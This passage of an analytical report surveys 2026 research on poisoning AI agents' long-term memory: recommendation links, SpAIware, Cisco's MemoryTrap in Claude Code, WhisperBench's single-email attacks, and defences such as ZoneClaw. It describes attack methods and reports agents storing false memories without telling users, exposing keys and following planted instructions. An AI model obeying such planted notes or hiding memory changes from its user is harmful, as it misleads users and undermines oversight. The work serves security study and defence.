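In June, Rehberger reported a more serious version to OpenAI. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a planted memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server. This continued in later conversations because the app loaded the memory each time. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 so that it could no longer send data out this way, but a website or document could still write to the memory.

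OpenAI had good reason to stop the theft first, since continuously copying someone's conversations is usually worse than planting a false note about their tastes. But its two responses suggest that it saw data loss as a security problem and altered memory as something else. Microsoft's study covers only altered memory.

Some later changes made planting harder. ChatGPT began to read web pages through a second model that couldn't access the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that researchers got past this separation, so asking ChatGPT to summarize a page could still change the user's memories. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote the advisory. According to SecurityWeek, ChatGPT also normally can't use its memory in the same chat as its connectors, which link it to workplace applications.

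However, ChatGPT's memory now draws on more sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from 2026, lists past chats and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Strangers write much of what is in a mailbox, so defenders have another source to consider, although the help page doesn't show that a hostile email could plant a memory.

### With every token revoked

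The companies in Microsoft's study didn't steal a credential or enter a connected system. Even if a user had revoked all the assistant's tokens before clicking the button, the assistant could still have saved the company's note and given biased advice because of it. The answer to the revocation question is therefore yes for any user whose assistant's memory actually changed.

Recommendation poisoning is a clearer test of the stronger claim than the thefts are. The malware that copied OpenClaw's memory files also took a token and private keys, and nobody knows whether the intruder at NEAR AI wanted the chat histories. The companies almost certainly wanted a lasting change to the assistant's memory, because they requested nothing else except the summary. However, Microsoft hasn't confirmed that any particular user was harmed.

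The stronger claim requires only that an attacker can have a reason to go after an agent's contents without touching another system. The companies had such a reason because they wanted customers and could reach them through an assistant's memory. That route runs through a person who reads the assistant's answer and makes a decision, and it includes no other computer system that a responder could disconnect.

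A company whose purchasing manager relies on an assistant has an interest in keeping suppliers' notes out of the assistant's memory, whether it calls the practice advertising or adware. The practice can be seen as advertising because the reader chose to click, could have inspected the link first, and can usually delete the note afterwards. Microsoft compares it to adware, which also promotes products from inside the user's own software without informed consent. That comparison seems fair when a button labelled as a summary also does something else.

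### Attempts and their effects

Microsoft's study did not measure how often an assistant's memory changed, how long the entries lasted, or whether anyone acted on a biased answer. Results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot.

Microsoft's post doesn't always distinguish attempts from effects. It describes an imagined finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice, then adds, "This isn’t a thought experiment." Microsoft had observed only companies' attempts to plant recommendations. The post's examples of a ruined business and a child exposed to an unsuitable game are also hypothetical. Microsoft sells security software and an assistant, so it has reasons to publicise the threat and to reassure people about Copilot.

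Several things have to happen before one of these links does any harm:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A company creates a link that asks for a place in memory | Microsoft found 50 distinct requests |
| Someone clicks it | Microsoft gives no figure |
| The assistant saves the note | Microsoft illustrates this with a made-up website, but gives no rate |
| The note is still there when a relevant question comes up | Microsoft gives no figure |
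| The note changes the answer | Hagar measured a large effect in an experiment on news sources |
| The user acts on the answer | Microsoft gives no figure |

In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the US midterm elections, giving every model the same ten search results for each question. When a model's memory included one sentence saying the user liked a news publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the rate for a right-leaning publisher rose from 8% to 58%. A note that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect.

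A note can also lead an assistant to cite worse sources without naming any of them. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The effect varied greatly between models, and the three OpenAI models never cited such an article.

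These results make it plausible that a planted recommendation would work once it was in the memory. But Hagar put the notes there directly and didn't test any commercial assistant. The search results also always included the preferred publisher, so the experiment doesn't show that a note could lead an assistant to a company it would not otherwise have found.

The company's gain depends heavily on the missing figures. Suppose 1,000 people click a company's link, the assistant saves the note for 100 of them, and 50 of those later ask one relevant question each. If the note had the same effect as in Hagar's experiment, the company would gain a place among the first three sources in about 17 to 20 answers. If the assistant saved the note for only 10 people, and five of them asked a question, the gain would be about two answers. Microsoft's count of attempts is consistent with either result, or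 with no effect.

It is harder still to estimate how many of those people would act on the answer. In an experiment described in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), many participants said that a chatbot had influenced their decisions. But the experiment involved advertisements in the chatbot's answers, not planted memories, and people aren't always good judges of what influenced them.

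Planted notes may become more effective as assistants improve. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for how well ChatGPT follows stored preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. An assistant that follows real preferences more reliably will probably follow false ones more reliably too, unless it also gets better at rejecting them.

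### Looking for a later count

In a June 2026 follow-up about protecting memory in its products, Microsoft (2026) gave no new count of attempts. The nearest wider count covers instructions in web pages. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, along with two smaller sources. They found 1,521 instructions, on 139 hosts, meant to improve someone's reputation with AI systems. Of these, 542 demanded that the AI cite a particular source, and all 542 came from two hosts, so a few websites can account for a large part of such a total.

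These figures can't show whether recommendation poisoning has grown since February. The crawl is older than Microsoft's report, and the researchers didn't count summary links or changes to memory. In their tests, models followed instructions in web pages at most 8% of the time. That rate may not apply to the companies' links, because an assistant receives the instructions in those links as if they came from its user.

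SecurityWeek reports that Google also scanned saved copies of public web pages and found instructions aimed at AI systems, including search optimisation, pranks and some malicious attacks. Like the larger crawl, this is evidence that website owners try to influence AI systems, but it doesn't show how often their instructions reach an assistant's memory.

Some organisations could now fill part of the gap themselves. Microsoft 365 Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs, where security analysts can search them, according to Microsoft's June post. Microsoft's earlier post describes how to find employees who clicked suspicious links to assistants. By comparing the two sets of records, a company could estimate how many clicks led to a change in memory.

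It would still have trouble finding out which answers the change had affected. Search Engine Journal cites a report by the research company SparkToro, which found that AI systems' brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query, so one odd recommendation proves little. Someone would have to ask the same question many times with and without the note, as Hagar did.

Individual users have fewer records to check. When OpenAI introduced the memory feature, its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* warned that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories that came from it. ChatGPT now also compiles memories in the background, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the summary page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers, so a user who finds no suspicious entry there can't be sure that none exists.

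## A coding agent's altered memory: Cisco's finding in Claude Code

The companies in Microsoft's study could only ask an assistant to save a note about them, but a program running on someone's computer can change an agent's notes directly. Researchers at Cisco demonstrated this in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named the finding MemoryTrap.

### Why a coding agent keeps notes

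Claude Code saves notes as it works so that developers don't have to keep re-explaining their working habits. Anthropic lists four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has given, decisions and deadlines that the agent couldn't work out from the code, and places to look outside the project, such as a bug tracker. The feature is on by default. Each project has its own notes, which the user can read and edit as ordinary text.

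Claude Code loads the beginning of the project's notes at the start of every session. In the version that Cisco tested, the first 200 lines went into the system prompt, the instructions that an agent's maker places before the conversation. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than anything else in the context, so a note that the team likes short function names had nearly the same authority as Anthropic's own rules for the agent. This did little harm while the notes came from the user's own work, but anyone who could alter them could instruct the agent with that authority.

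### One approved installation

In Cisco's demonstration, a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project from an untrusted source. The agent offered to install extra packages the project needed, and the user approved. The installation ran hostile code, which altered the agent's notes for every project on the machine, along with some of its general settings. In later sessions, the agent trusted the altered notes as if the user had written them.

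The hostile program wrote to the agent's memory itself, so nobody had to deceive the model into saving anything. MemoryTrap therefore required more access than the WhisperBench experiments, in which an email was enough.

The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it every time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. A sound answer would keep the key out of the code, for example in a secrets manager. The altered agent instead recommended writing it into a source file that the developer would share with colleagues, offered to set this up, and gave no warning.

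These demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but they give no success rate. Cisco doesn't report how many times it asked about the key, which model it used, or how an unaltered agent answered the same question. The hostile program had also changed the agent's settings, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the notes alone.

### What version 2.1.50 changed

Cisco reported the problem to Anthropic. According to Cisco, Claude Code version 2.1.50, released in February 2026, removed users' memories from the system prompt. A Cisco researcher who worked on the finding calls this "the right fix for the path we found" in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks.

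The public evidence for the fix comes mainly from Cisco. The fix doesn't appear in the release notes reproduced in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.50*, though software companies often leave security changes out of such notes. The number of people who had the feature at the time is also unclear. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists automatic notes as requiring version 2.1.59 or later, but Cisco had found them in an earlier version. Perhaps Anthropic was still introducing the feature gradually, in which case MemoryTrap could have affected fewer users.

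The fix gave the notes less authority, but Claude Code still loads them into the agent's context at the start of every session. Anthropic describes them as context that the agent takes into account rather than settings that the software enforces. According to Tech Dev Notes, a later release made the agent save corrections and preferences more readily but treat memories as something to check.

Some memory still goes into a system prompt. Claude Code can hand work to subagents, which are helpers with their own instructions and context. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a developer turns on persistent memory for a subagent, the beginning of the subagent's notes goes into its system prompt.

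Nothing in Cisco's account suggests that the update repaired notes that a hostile program had already changed. A user who installed it would still have had to read the notes and delete the false ones.

### Do agents obey altered notes outside the system prompt?

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to memory files that someone has already altered. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted hostile instructions in files that the agent consults from one session to the next. They then gave ordinary tasks to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The instructions were meant to make the agent expose a private key, install a library version with known security flaws, or recommend a particular brand of credit card.

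Each trial consisted of a relevant task, an unrelated session, and another relevant task. The table shows how often the agent followed the instruction during the first task, and how often the instruction was still in the files at the end. Each figure comes from ten trials.

| Model | Expose a key | Install the flawed library | Recommend the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Followed 60%, remained 100% | Followed 80%, remained 100% | Followed 10%, remained 60% |
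| Claude Opus 4.7 | Followed 0%, remained 100% | Followed 70%, remained 100% | Followed 0%, remained 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | Followed 30%, remained 0% | Followed 0%, remained 100% | Followed 40%, remained 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Followed 0%, remained 20% | Followed 80%, remained 100% | Followed 100%, remained 100% |

None of the text planted for Claude Code was in its system prompt, yet Opus 4.7 installed the flawed library in seven of ten trials. Removing notes from the system prompt may make a model less likely to obey them, but it doesn't ensure that the model will ignore them. The models resisted the obviously harmful instruction about the key more often than the one about the library, which looked like a routine project requirement.

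Agents that refused a malicious instruction also didn't always remove it from memory. Opus 4.7 recognised the instruction about the credit card as a probable attack and ignored it, but usually asked the user whether to delete it. This is reasonable caution about editing someone else's files, but if the instruction stays, a later session with a weaker model might obey it. GPT-5.2 never installed the library, but this wasn't evidence of better security, because in one case it copied the instruction into a more trusted file and told the user to carry it out.

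These rates don't apply directly to MemoryTrap. Gadgil and colleagues studied files that users write and maintain together with the agent, whereas Cisco's program altered notes that Claude Code manages for itself. They also planted the text themselves, and in early attempts they had difficulty getting an agent to overwrite its own trusted files by showing it hostile outside content. Ten trials is also a small sample, since an agent that obeyed an instruction 20% of the time would have about an 11% chance of never obeying it in ten trials. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including those in Hagar's experiment on news sources.

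### Where the trust boundary lies

According to Cisco, Anthropic's position is that Claude Code fully trusts the user's account on the machine. Anthropic intends programs running under that account to be able to change settings and memories. It also holds that the attack requires an untrusted project and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its own reply to MemoryTrap, but it has taken a similar position elsewhere. In an earlier 2026 version of its security page, Anthropic told users, "You’re responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." VentureBeat found that Anthropic also treated the user's decision to trust something as the boundary when it replied to several other security reports that year.

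Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) quotes one such reply in full, from a separate dispute. A researcher had objected that a user's trust in a project's folder also covered changes that strangers proposed later. Anthropic replied that the software was working as designed, and that malicious changes to a project the user already trusts are "outside the threat model of the trust prompt". The researcher agreed that this described the design accurately but thought the design was wrong, because trusting a project doesn't mean trusting every change anyone might propose to it.

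Anthropic has a strong argument about MemoryTrap. A program running with the user's permissions can normally change any file the user can, including an editor's settings and the project's source code. Claude Code can't reliably protect its notes from such a program unless something outside the user's account enforces the protection. Anthropic offers a sandbox that uses the operating system to limit what the agent's commands can reach, but the user has to turn it on.

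The argument is less convincing about what users could reasonably have known. The earlier security page also described write operations as "strictly confined to the project scope". That phrase may have referred only to the agent's own editing tools, but a user could easily have read it as a promise that an installation wouldn't alter notes outside the project. The current page is more accurate, warning that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

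Users also have limited ability to check what they install. In Cisco's demonstration, the agent itself proposed the installation, and few developers read the code of every package a project needs. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start by default in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. That model may catch an attack that a tired person would approve. But if it lets a hostile installation through, the user may never have been asked to approve it, which makes it harder to hold them responsible.

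Anthropic can be right that a program running as the user is allowed to alter the notes even if, as Cisco argues, the agent shouldn't have treated those notes as part of its most authoritative instructions. Anthropic changed how the agent treats the notes without giving up its position that such a program may alter them.

### What the attacker gains from altering memory

An attacker who can run code on a developer's machine already has many options. The malicious versions of LiteLLM, for example, searched for credentials and sent them off the machine. Altered memory matters for an exposure map only if it gives the attacker something more, and Cisco's account suggests three ways it might.

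Cisco reports that the changes affected every project and persisted after the machine restarted. However, each project has separate notes, so a false note in one wouldn't normally reach another. The hostile program reached them all because it could edit every project's notes and the general settings. The breadth of the attack therefore came from the program's access to the machine and is little evidence of the value of memory itself.

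**Influence on other people's code.** A developer who follows the agent's bad advice may share the resulting code with colleagues. The hostile program could have altered the source code directly, but a developer reviewing the changes might notice lines that nobody had asked for, whereas the agent's code arrives as part of work the developer requested. In the tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 often included the harmful code in a file it had been told to write. This makes it plausible that bad code could spread through the agent, but Cisco's demonstration ended with the advice and didn't show any code reaching a colleague.

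Cisco's claim that poisoned memory spreads between users has less support. The introduction to Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, presents MemoryTrap as showing how one poisoned memory can reach other users and subagents. In the interview itself, Habler describes this as something that might happen in systems that share context, and mentions no test of it. Habler also recommends governing memory as strictly as passwords and identities.

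According to Claude Code's documentation, the main agent's notes stay on one machine, and ordinary subagents don't load them. However, a subagent that starts as a copy of the current conversation inherits everything in that conversation. Teams can also share project instructions and some subagents' notes through version control, the system that records and distributes changes to code. A false entry could spread through these shared files, although Cisco has not shown an attack that does this. Teams should therefore review changes to the files as carefully as changes to code.

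The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes the closest measurement, a controlled test by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev on agents that share stored context. A warning that the context came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. This supports Habler's general concern about agents trusting each other's notes, but it isn't evidence that MemoryTrap spread from one person to another.

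**Survival after the original program is gone** is the best supported of the three. Removing a package doesn't restore the text it changed, and Claude Code keeps its notes until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The routine deletion of old conversation records doesn't delete them. Cisco doesn't describe removing the package and testing the agent again, but the notes' survival follows from how they are stored.

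Other altered settings would survive too, but a false note in memory is easier to overlook because it can look like an ordinary project convention, and a scan for malicious programs probably wouldn't flag it. At least some attackers seem to have noticed this advantage. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious add-ons for agents altered memory files to persist.

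The answer to the revocation question is therefore yes for the notes themselves, as it was for the planted recommendations. But MemoryTrap is a less clear example because the attacker had already compromised the computer the agent ran on, so much of the possible damage would belong on an exposure map even if the agent had no memory.

Because such an attack alters the agent's memory, the team cleaning up has to do more than remove the package and replace the keys. It also has to check the notes for every project, the agent's settings, and any code the agent wrote while the false notes were in place. In tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first tasks and 100% of second ones. The researchers attribute the increase to harmful code left from the first task, which they say made the agent less suspicious when it saw the same instruction again.

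## False memories from one email: the WhisperBench experiments

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) reported that an outsider could often plant a false memory in a personal agent by sending its owner one email. The researchers called their set of test cases WhisperBench. By comparison, Cisco's researchers needed a hostile program on the user's computer to alter an agent's memory, and the companies in Microsoft's study needed a reader to click a button.

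### Stored, unnoticed and acted on

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions. The agent had to store the false memory. Its reply had to give the user no sign of this, such as a warning about the email or a remark that it had updated its notes. Then, in a later session without the email in context, the memory had to change how the agent handled a request.

Earlier tests mostly covered one of these stages. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory. MINJA (2025) dropped that assumption but still required the attacker to talk to the agent. Other tests measured only whether a hidden instruction took effect immediately.

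Testing only one stage of an attack can overstate or understate the danger. A test that starts with the false note already in memory can't show whether an outsider could have put it there. Five simple attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried for comparison never got a false memory into an agent running GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting only stored memories can also overstate the danger. An agent running MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 55 of 56 cases when the user asked it to check the mail, but only 12 of the attacks met all three conditions, mostly because the model wrote out its reasoning where the user could read it. A test that looked only at the agent's reply to the email would have missed every background attack on GPT-5.4, because none of the replies revealed the attack.

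### 108 cases and a working mail server

Each WhisperBench case consists of a false memory, an inbox with ordinary emails and one from the attacker, a later request from the user, and criteria for judging the agent's response. The researchers ran a real mail server, and the agent fetched messages from it with an ordinary email tool. The cases cover health and safety, financial loss, the integrity of information, cybersecurity, and disruption to everyday operations. Some of the false memories are about facts and others are about preferences.

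The researchers ran every case two ways. In the foreground, the user asks the agent to check the inbox and reads its reply. In the background, a scheduler wakes the agent at intervals to look for urgent mail, and the user may see nothing if the agent finds none. The attacker doesn't know which way the email will be read or which model the agent uses, and gets only one attempt.

To check that each memory could do harm, the researchers first put it directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. They kept the 108 of 200 candidates that changed the agent's behaviour. This check is sensible, but it probably raises the success rates, especially for that combination of agent and model, because it removed memories the agent would have ignored. The researchers developed the attack on 52 of the remaining cases and tested it on the other 56.

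### How often it worked

When the agent checked mail in the background, the attack met all three conditions in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent running Sonnet 4.6 that the researchers had built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a kit for making agents. The rates were lower when the user asked for the mail check. The table gives the number of cases out of 56.

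| Model | Background: stored | Background: all three conditions | Foreground: stored | Foreground: all three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 49 | 53 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 40 | 29 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 45 | 52 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 54 | 42 | 54 | 24 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53 | 44 | 55 | 12 |

Sonnet 4.6 resisted best when deciding what to store. Once it had saved a false memory, the rest of the attack nearly always succeeded. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran in different agents, so the difference between their results may not be entirely due to the models. Both Sonnet models ran in agents built with the same kit, and the newer one stored far fewer false memories. Across all six models, agents stored false memories about cybersecurity roughly as often as other false memories, but were less likely to act on them.

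The type of memory made little difference. The researchers replaced OpenClaw's files with Mem0, a memory system that retrieves the notes that most closely match the current request. With GPT-5.4, the attack still succeeded in 48 of 56 background cases, one fewer than with the files. With the same model, it also succeeded in 45 background cases on NanoClaw and 46 on Hermes, two other agents.

### A user who asks what the agent did

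The most effective countermeasure in these experiments was for the user to ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. This reduced full successes in the foreground from 42 to 1 for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and from 27 to 13 for the Sonnet 4.6 agent. But OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 38 cases. Asking mainly gave the user a chance to notice the false memory, which they would then have had to delete.

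Zhang and colleagues also tested three existing defences. DataSentinel, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions, missed 91.59% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the Claude agent.

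These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 56. For example, 49.07% is 53 of 108, so the defence tests probably included cases the researchers had used to develop the attack. The defences might do somewhat better on new cases.

The main results have other limits. The researchers used test accounts and invented user profiles, and each agent started with a clean workspace rather than months of real notes. The attacker's email was already in the inbox when the test began, so a spam filter couldn't have blocked it. The researchers also assumed that users don't watch the agent's tool calls or read its memory, which seems realistic for most individuals but less so for a company that logs every change to an agent's memory. They didn't measure how long a false memory lasts over weeks of use. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may resist the attack better,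 just as Sonnet 4.6 resisted it better than Sonnet 4.5.

### Other experiments in 2026

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) also studied an office assistant that reads emails and calendar invitations. It tested five memory designs with four models. The agents stored the hostile material in about 98% of trials and acted on it in about 60%. The storage rate is less surprising than WhisperBench's because most of these agents save whatever they process, whereas OpenClaw had to decide to make a note. The study also didn't require the attack to go unnoticed.

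The least vulnerable design tested was ExpeL, which acted on the false material in 28% to 63% of trials, depending on the model. ExpeL stores examples of how it completed earlier tasks, and the researchers think it treated the planted material as another example rather than as an established fact.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these tests, with 1,227 cases and ten models. The hostile material arrived through a user's messages, a tool's output or another agent. Without a defence, the planted memory produced the attacker's intended response in 62.55% of trials on average. Memory designs that kept each message whole were the most vulnerable, and those that broke messages into separate facts were the least. Similarly, Torres and colleagues found that the few attacks that failed at storage did so in designs that rewrite what they save. But WhisperBench's attack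 worked almost as well on Mem0, one of those designs, as on files. Rewriting notes may therefore give some protection, but not much against a well-prepared email.

An agent can form a false memory without a hidden instruction. In March, four months before WhisperBench, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what OpenClaw picks up during background runs (*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*). They built a copy of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, and filled it with ordinary misinformation about software versions, investments and academic papers. OpenClaw processed its background reading in the same session as its conversation with the user, so false claims from the site could carry over into that conversation.

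In this study, the agent saved misinformation only when the user prompted it to save something. After a casual hint to write down anything interesting, it saved the false claim in 27% of trials. After an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings, it did so in 91%. With the explicit request, the claim misled the agent in a later session in 76% of trials, or 42% when it could search the web. WhisperBench's attack, by contrast, had to get the agent to save a false memory without such a request from the user.

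The March results come from a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Someone later proposed removing uneventful background runs from the session's record. Zhang and colleagues didn't think this would eliminate the underlying risk, because the agent would still read outside material in the same session.

The success rates in these studies aren't directly comparable because each study used different attacks and defined success differently. In all of them, though, agents in early and mid-2026 often stored false material from outsiders and later relied on it. The researchers ran every experiment on systems they controlled, so the results can't be used to estimate how often criminals do this.

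### Why a filter can pass a false entry

A filter that checks new memories can look for signs of an attack, such as a command addressed to the model, but a false statement may contain none. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) gives the example of a memory stating that a user has 15 Spotify playlists when the user has 20. To detect the error, the filter would need access to the correct number, and if that were available, the agent wouldn't need the memory.

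Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory system he develops. In a separate test, its filter had caught 83% of hidden instructions, but here it accepted all 360 plain false statements. Those statements made up 1.2% of the stored material, yet the share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The result is more credible because it reflects badly on his own product.

A message's tone can also affect whether a filter catches it. When Torres and colleagues asked a ChatGPT model to look for hidden instructions, it caught 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or polite statements of false facts. DataFilter, a model trained for this purpose, caught none of them.

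Some entries are also harmless when the agent saves them. Gao and colleagues tested innocuous notes that became harmful only in combination, and dormant notes that mattered only during a particular task. A filter that compared each new entry with the existing memory cut the success rate of single, openly harmful notes from 45% to 5%, but combined notes still succeeded 23% of the time and dormant notes 28%. The best combination of defences they tested reduced the overall success rate from 62.55% to 10.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

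Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, that scores each memory before the agent stores it and can screen it again when the agent retrieves it. With both checks at their strictest, the attack succeeded in fewer than 12% of trials on average for three of the models and in about 20% for the fourth, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The agents lost little accuracy. The difference between models was larger with the storage check alone, which let through 77% of hostile entries with Llama and 15% on average with the others. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

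### Trusting the source instead

Even if the text doesn't reveal a falsehood, its source may justify caution, but many memory systems don't use it when choosing which notes to load. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), retrieval ranks memories by similarity without checking trust, so a convincing false note can rank as highly as a genuine one. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the source can also be lost when an agent's own summary keeps the harmful part of a message but not the record that it came from a stranger.

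Karunanidhi found that the small ranking penalty for untrusted sources in his released product had no measurable effect. A larger penalty restored much of the lost accuracy, but only by shutting out almost all untrusted material. When the correct answers also came from untrusted sources, the agent answered only about 5 of 120 questions correctly. An assistant that learns about its user's work mainly from other people's emails could have this problem.

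### ZoneClaw

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ZoneClaw*, proposed in October that an agent should be able to remember a stranger's claim without being allowed to act on it. OpenClaw normally loads its memory files together, with no label to distinguish the user's instructions from something a forum post claimed. ZoneClaw divides them into three zones according to the authority of what they contain:

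- a policy zone with the user's own rules, which no part of the agent can change
- a trusted zone with facts that the user has confirmed or that the agent has checked against trusted information
- an untrusted zone with claims from outside, stored along with their source.

ZoneClaw also splits the agent into four roles. An observer reads emails and websites and writes claims into the untrusted zone, but can't act in the outside world. A planner and an executor carry out the user's requests without seeing that zone. Only a gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted zone, after checking it against the user's rules and the information already there. If a stranger's email announces a new rule for sending reports, the agent can record the announcement without following the rule.

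The researchers tested attacks in which a planted memory made the agent copy emails or chat messages to an attacker, or rely on documentation or a shop chosen by the attacker. Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 of 480 trials to 6 of 480. The agent completed the user's later task correctly in 458 trials. The next table compares ZoneClaw with other defences on Sonnet 4.6, combining the results for all four kinds of attack.

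| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent saves and loads memory as usual | 97 |
| MELON | Blocks actions that outside text would prompt even without the user's request | 97 |
| Watcher | Reviews each proposed change to memory | 82 |
| ClawGuard | Checks the agent's actions against rules for the current task | 72 |
| PrivSep | Separates the part that reads outside text from the part that acts | 60 |
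| ZoneClaw | Keeps outside claims from guiding actions until the gatekeeper approves them | 0 |

Ma and colleagues adapted the other defences to this setting themselves, so the original developers might have got better results, but the failures are still informative. ClawGuard stopped every attempt to copy emails to an outside address, but attempts to copy chat messages succeeded in 28 of 30 trials. The chat channel looked like a normal internal destination, so recognising the problem required comparing that channel with the one the user had approved.

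The gatekeeper accepts some information from outside. In a separate test, it moved three harmless new facts into the trusted zone in all 30 trials, and in another 30 it never promoted an attacker's procedure. This makes ZoneClaw more useful than a blanket ban. But if a new fact that arrives in an email can become trusted, so might a false one that contradicts nothing in the trusted zone. The main attacks were meant to change a procedure or the source that the agent consulted, so they don't show whether this would happen. WhisperBench's false facts and preferences would be a useful further test.

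ZoneClaw also makes the agent slower. In 15 trials of one email scenario, the protected agent took 2.26 times as long as an unprotected one (about 177 seconds compared with 78) and cost 1.74 times as much in model fees. Most of the delay came from the roles waiting for each other, and the researchers think they could shorten it. On 30 ordinary office tasks with no attack, the agent's average score was 47.0% with ZoneClaw and 50.6% without a defence. With so few tasks, that difference is too small to mean much.

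The prototype limits what each role can see and which tools it can use, but it doesn't rely on the operating system's access controls, so the separation between roles is only as strong as the software that enforces it. Ma and colleagues also tried two attacks designed with full knowledge of ZoneClaw, and both failed in all 15 trials. Independent attackers with more time might find one that works.

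### When the email and the session are gone

Suppose an email leads an agent to save a false note that its user has no drug allergies. Deleting the email or ending the session doesn't delete the note. If the owner then revokes the agent's access to the mailbox, the agent can't read any more hostile mail, but it can still load the note and give dangerous advice. So the answer to the revocation question is yes once the agent has stored the falsehood.

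The agent fetched the message with its own mail token, so revoking that token would have kept the message out only if the owner had done it before the fetch. Revoking it would also have blocked all the user's other mail. But the attacker never had or needed the token, so the owner would have had no theft to respond to.

If the planted memory is a rule to copy outgoing emails to a stranger, revoking the agent's permission to send mail may only postpone the harm. The copying would presumably start if the owner later reconnected the account without checking the memory.

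These experiments support the stronger claim more clearly than MemoryTrap does, because the attacker hadn't taken over the computer running the agent. They can't show that anyone outside a laboratory wants to corrupt an agent's memory, but other evidence does, such as the companies that tried to plant recommendations.

Correcting the memory may also take more than adding the right information. Many memory systems mark a replaced fact as invalid but keep it, so that people can see what the agent knew earlier. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five such systems with an organisation's old policy and its replacement. None reliably enforced the change in every case. Two returned both versions and ranked the old one higher, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

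The old policies in that study were genuine, but a false note planted by an attacker could come back in the same way after someone has marked it as invalid. To check for this after a correction, a team can start a new session, ask the agent something that depends on the note, and see which version it uses.

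## Research graphs that represent memory and context

An access graph without a node for the agent's memory can't show a stolen or altered note. BloodHound users can add such a node themselves, but they then have to decide which edges it needs and what to count.

To show how an agent's memory could be stolen, the map needs an edge to the memory from everyone who can read it, including whoever runs the machine or service that stores it. It also needs a record of whose information the memory holds. To show how the memory could be altered, the map needs an edge to it from everyone who can write to it, including people whose emails the agent reads, and an edge from the memory to every session that loads it.

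The edges run from the memory to the sessions because a false note in the memory influences the sessions that load it. In an ordinary access graph, they would run the other way, because the sessions can read the memory. Shi and colleagues describe the usual graph measure of impact as the set of resources a subject can access in a permission graph. A memory file has no permissions, so its impact by that measure is zero.

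### Forty users and one shared memory

Suppose the invented support assistant keeps a single memory for all 40 users, with notes on each one, such as which customers they look after and when they will be on leave. The software loads this memory in every session. The company then removes the "acts as" edge that let the assistant use its maker's access.

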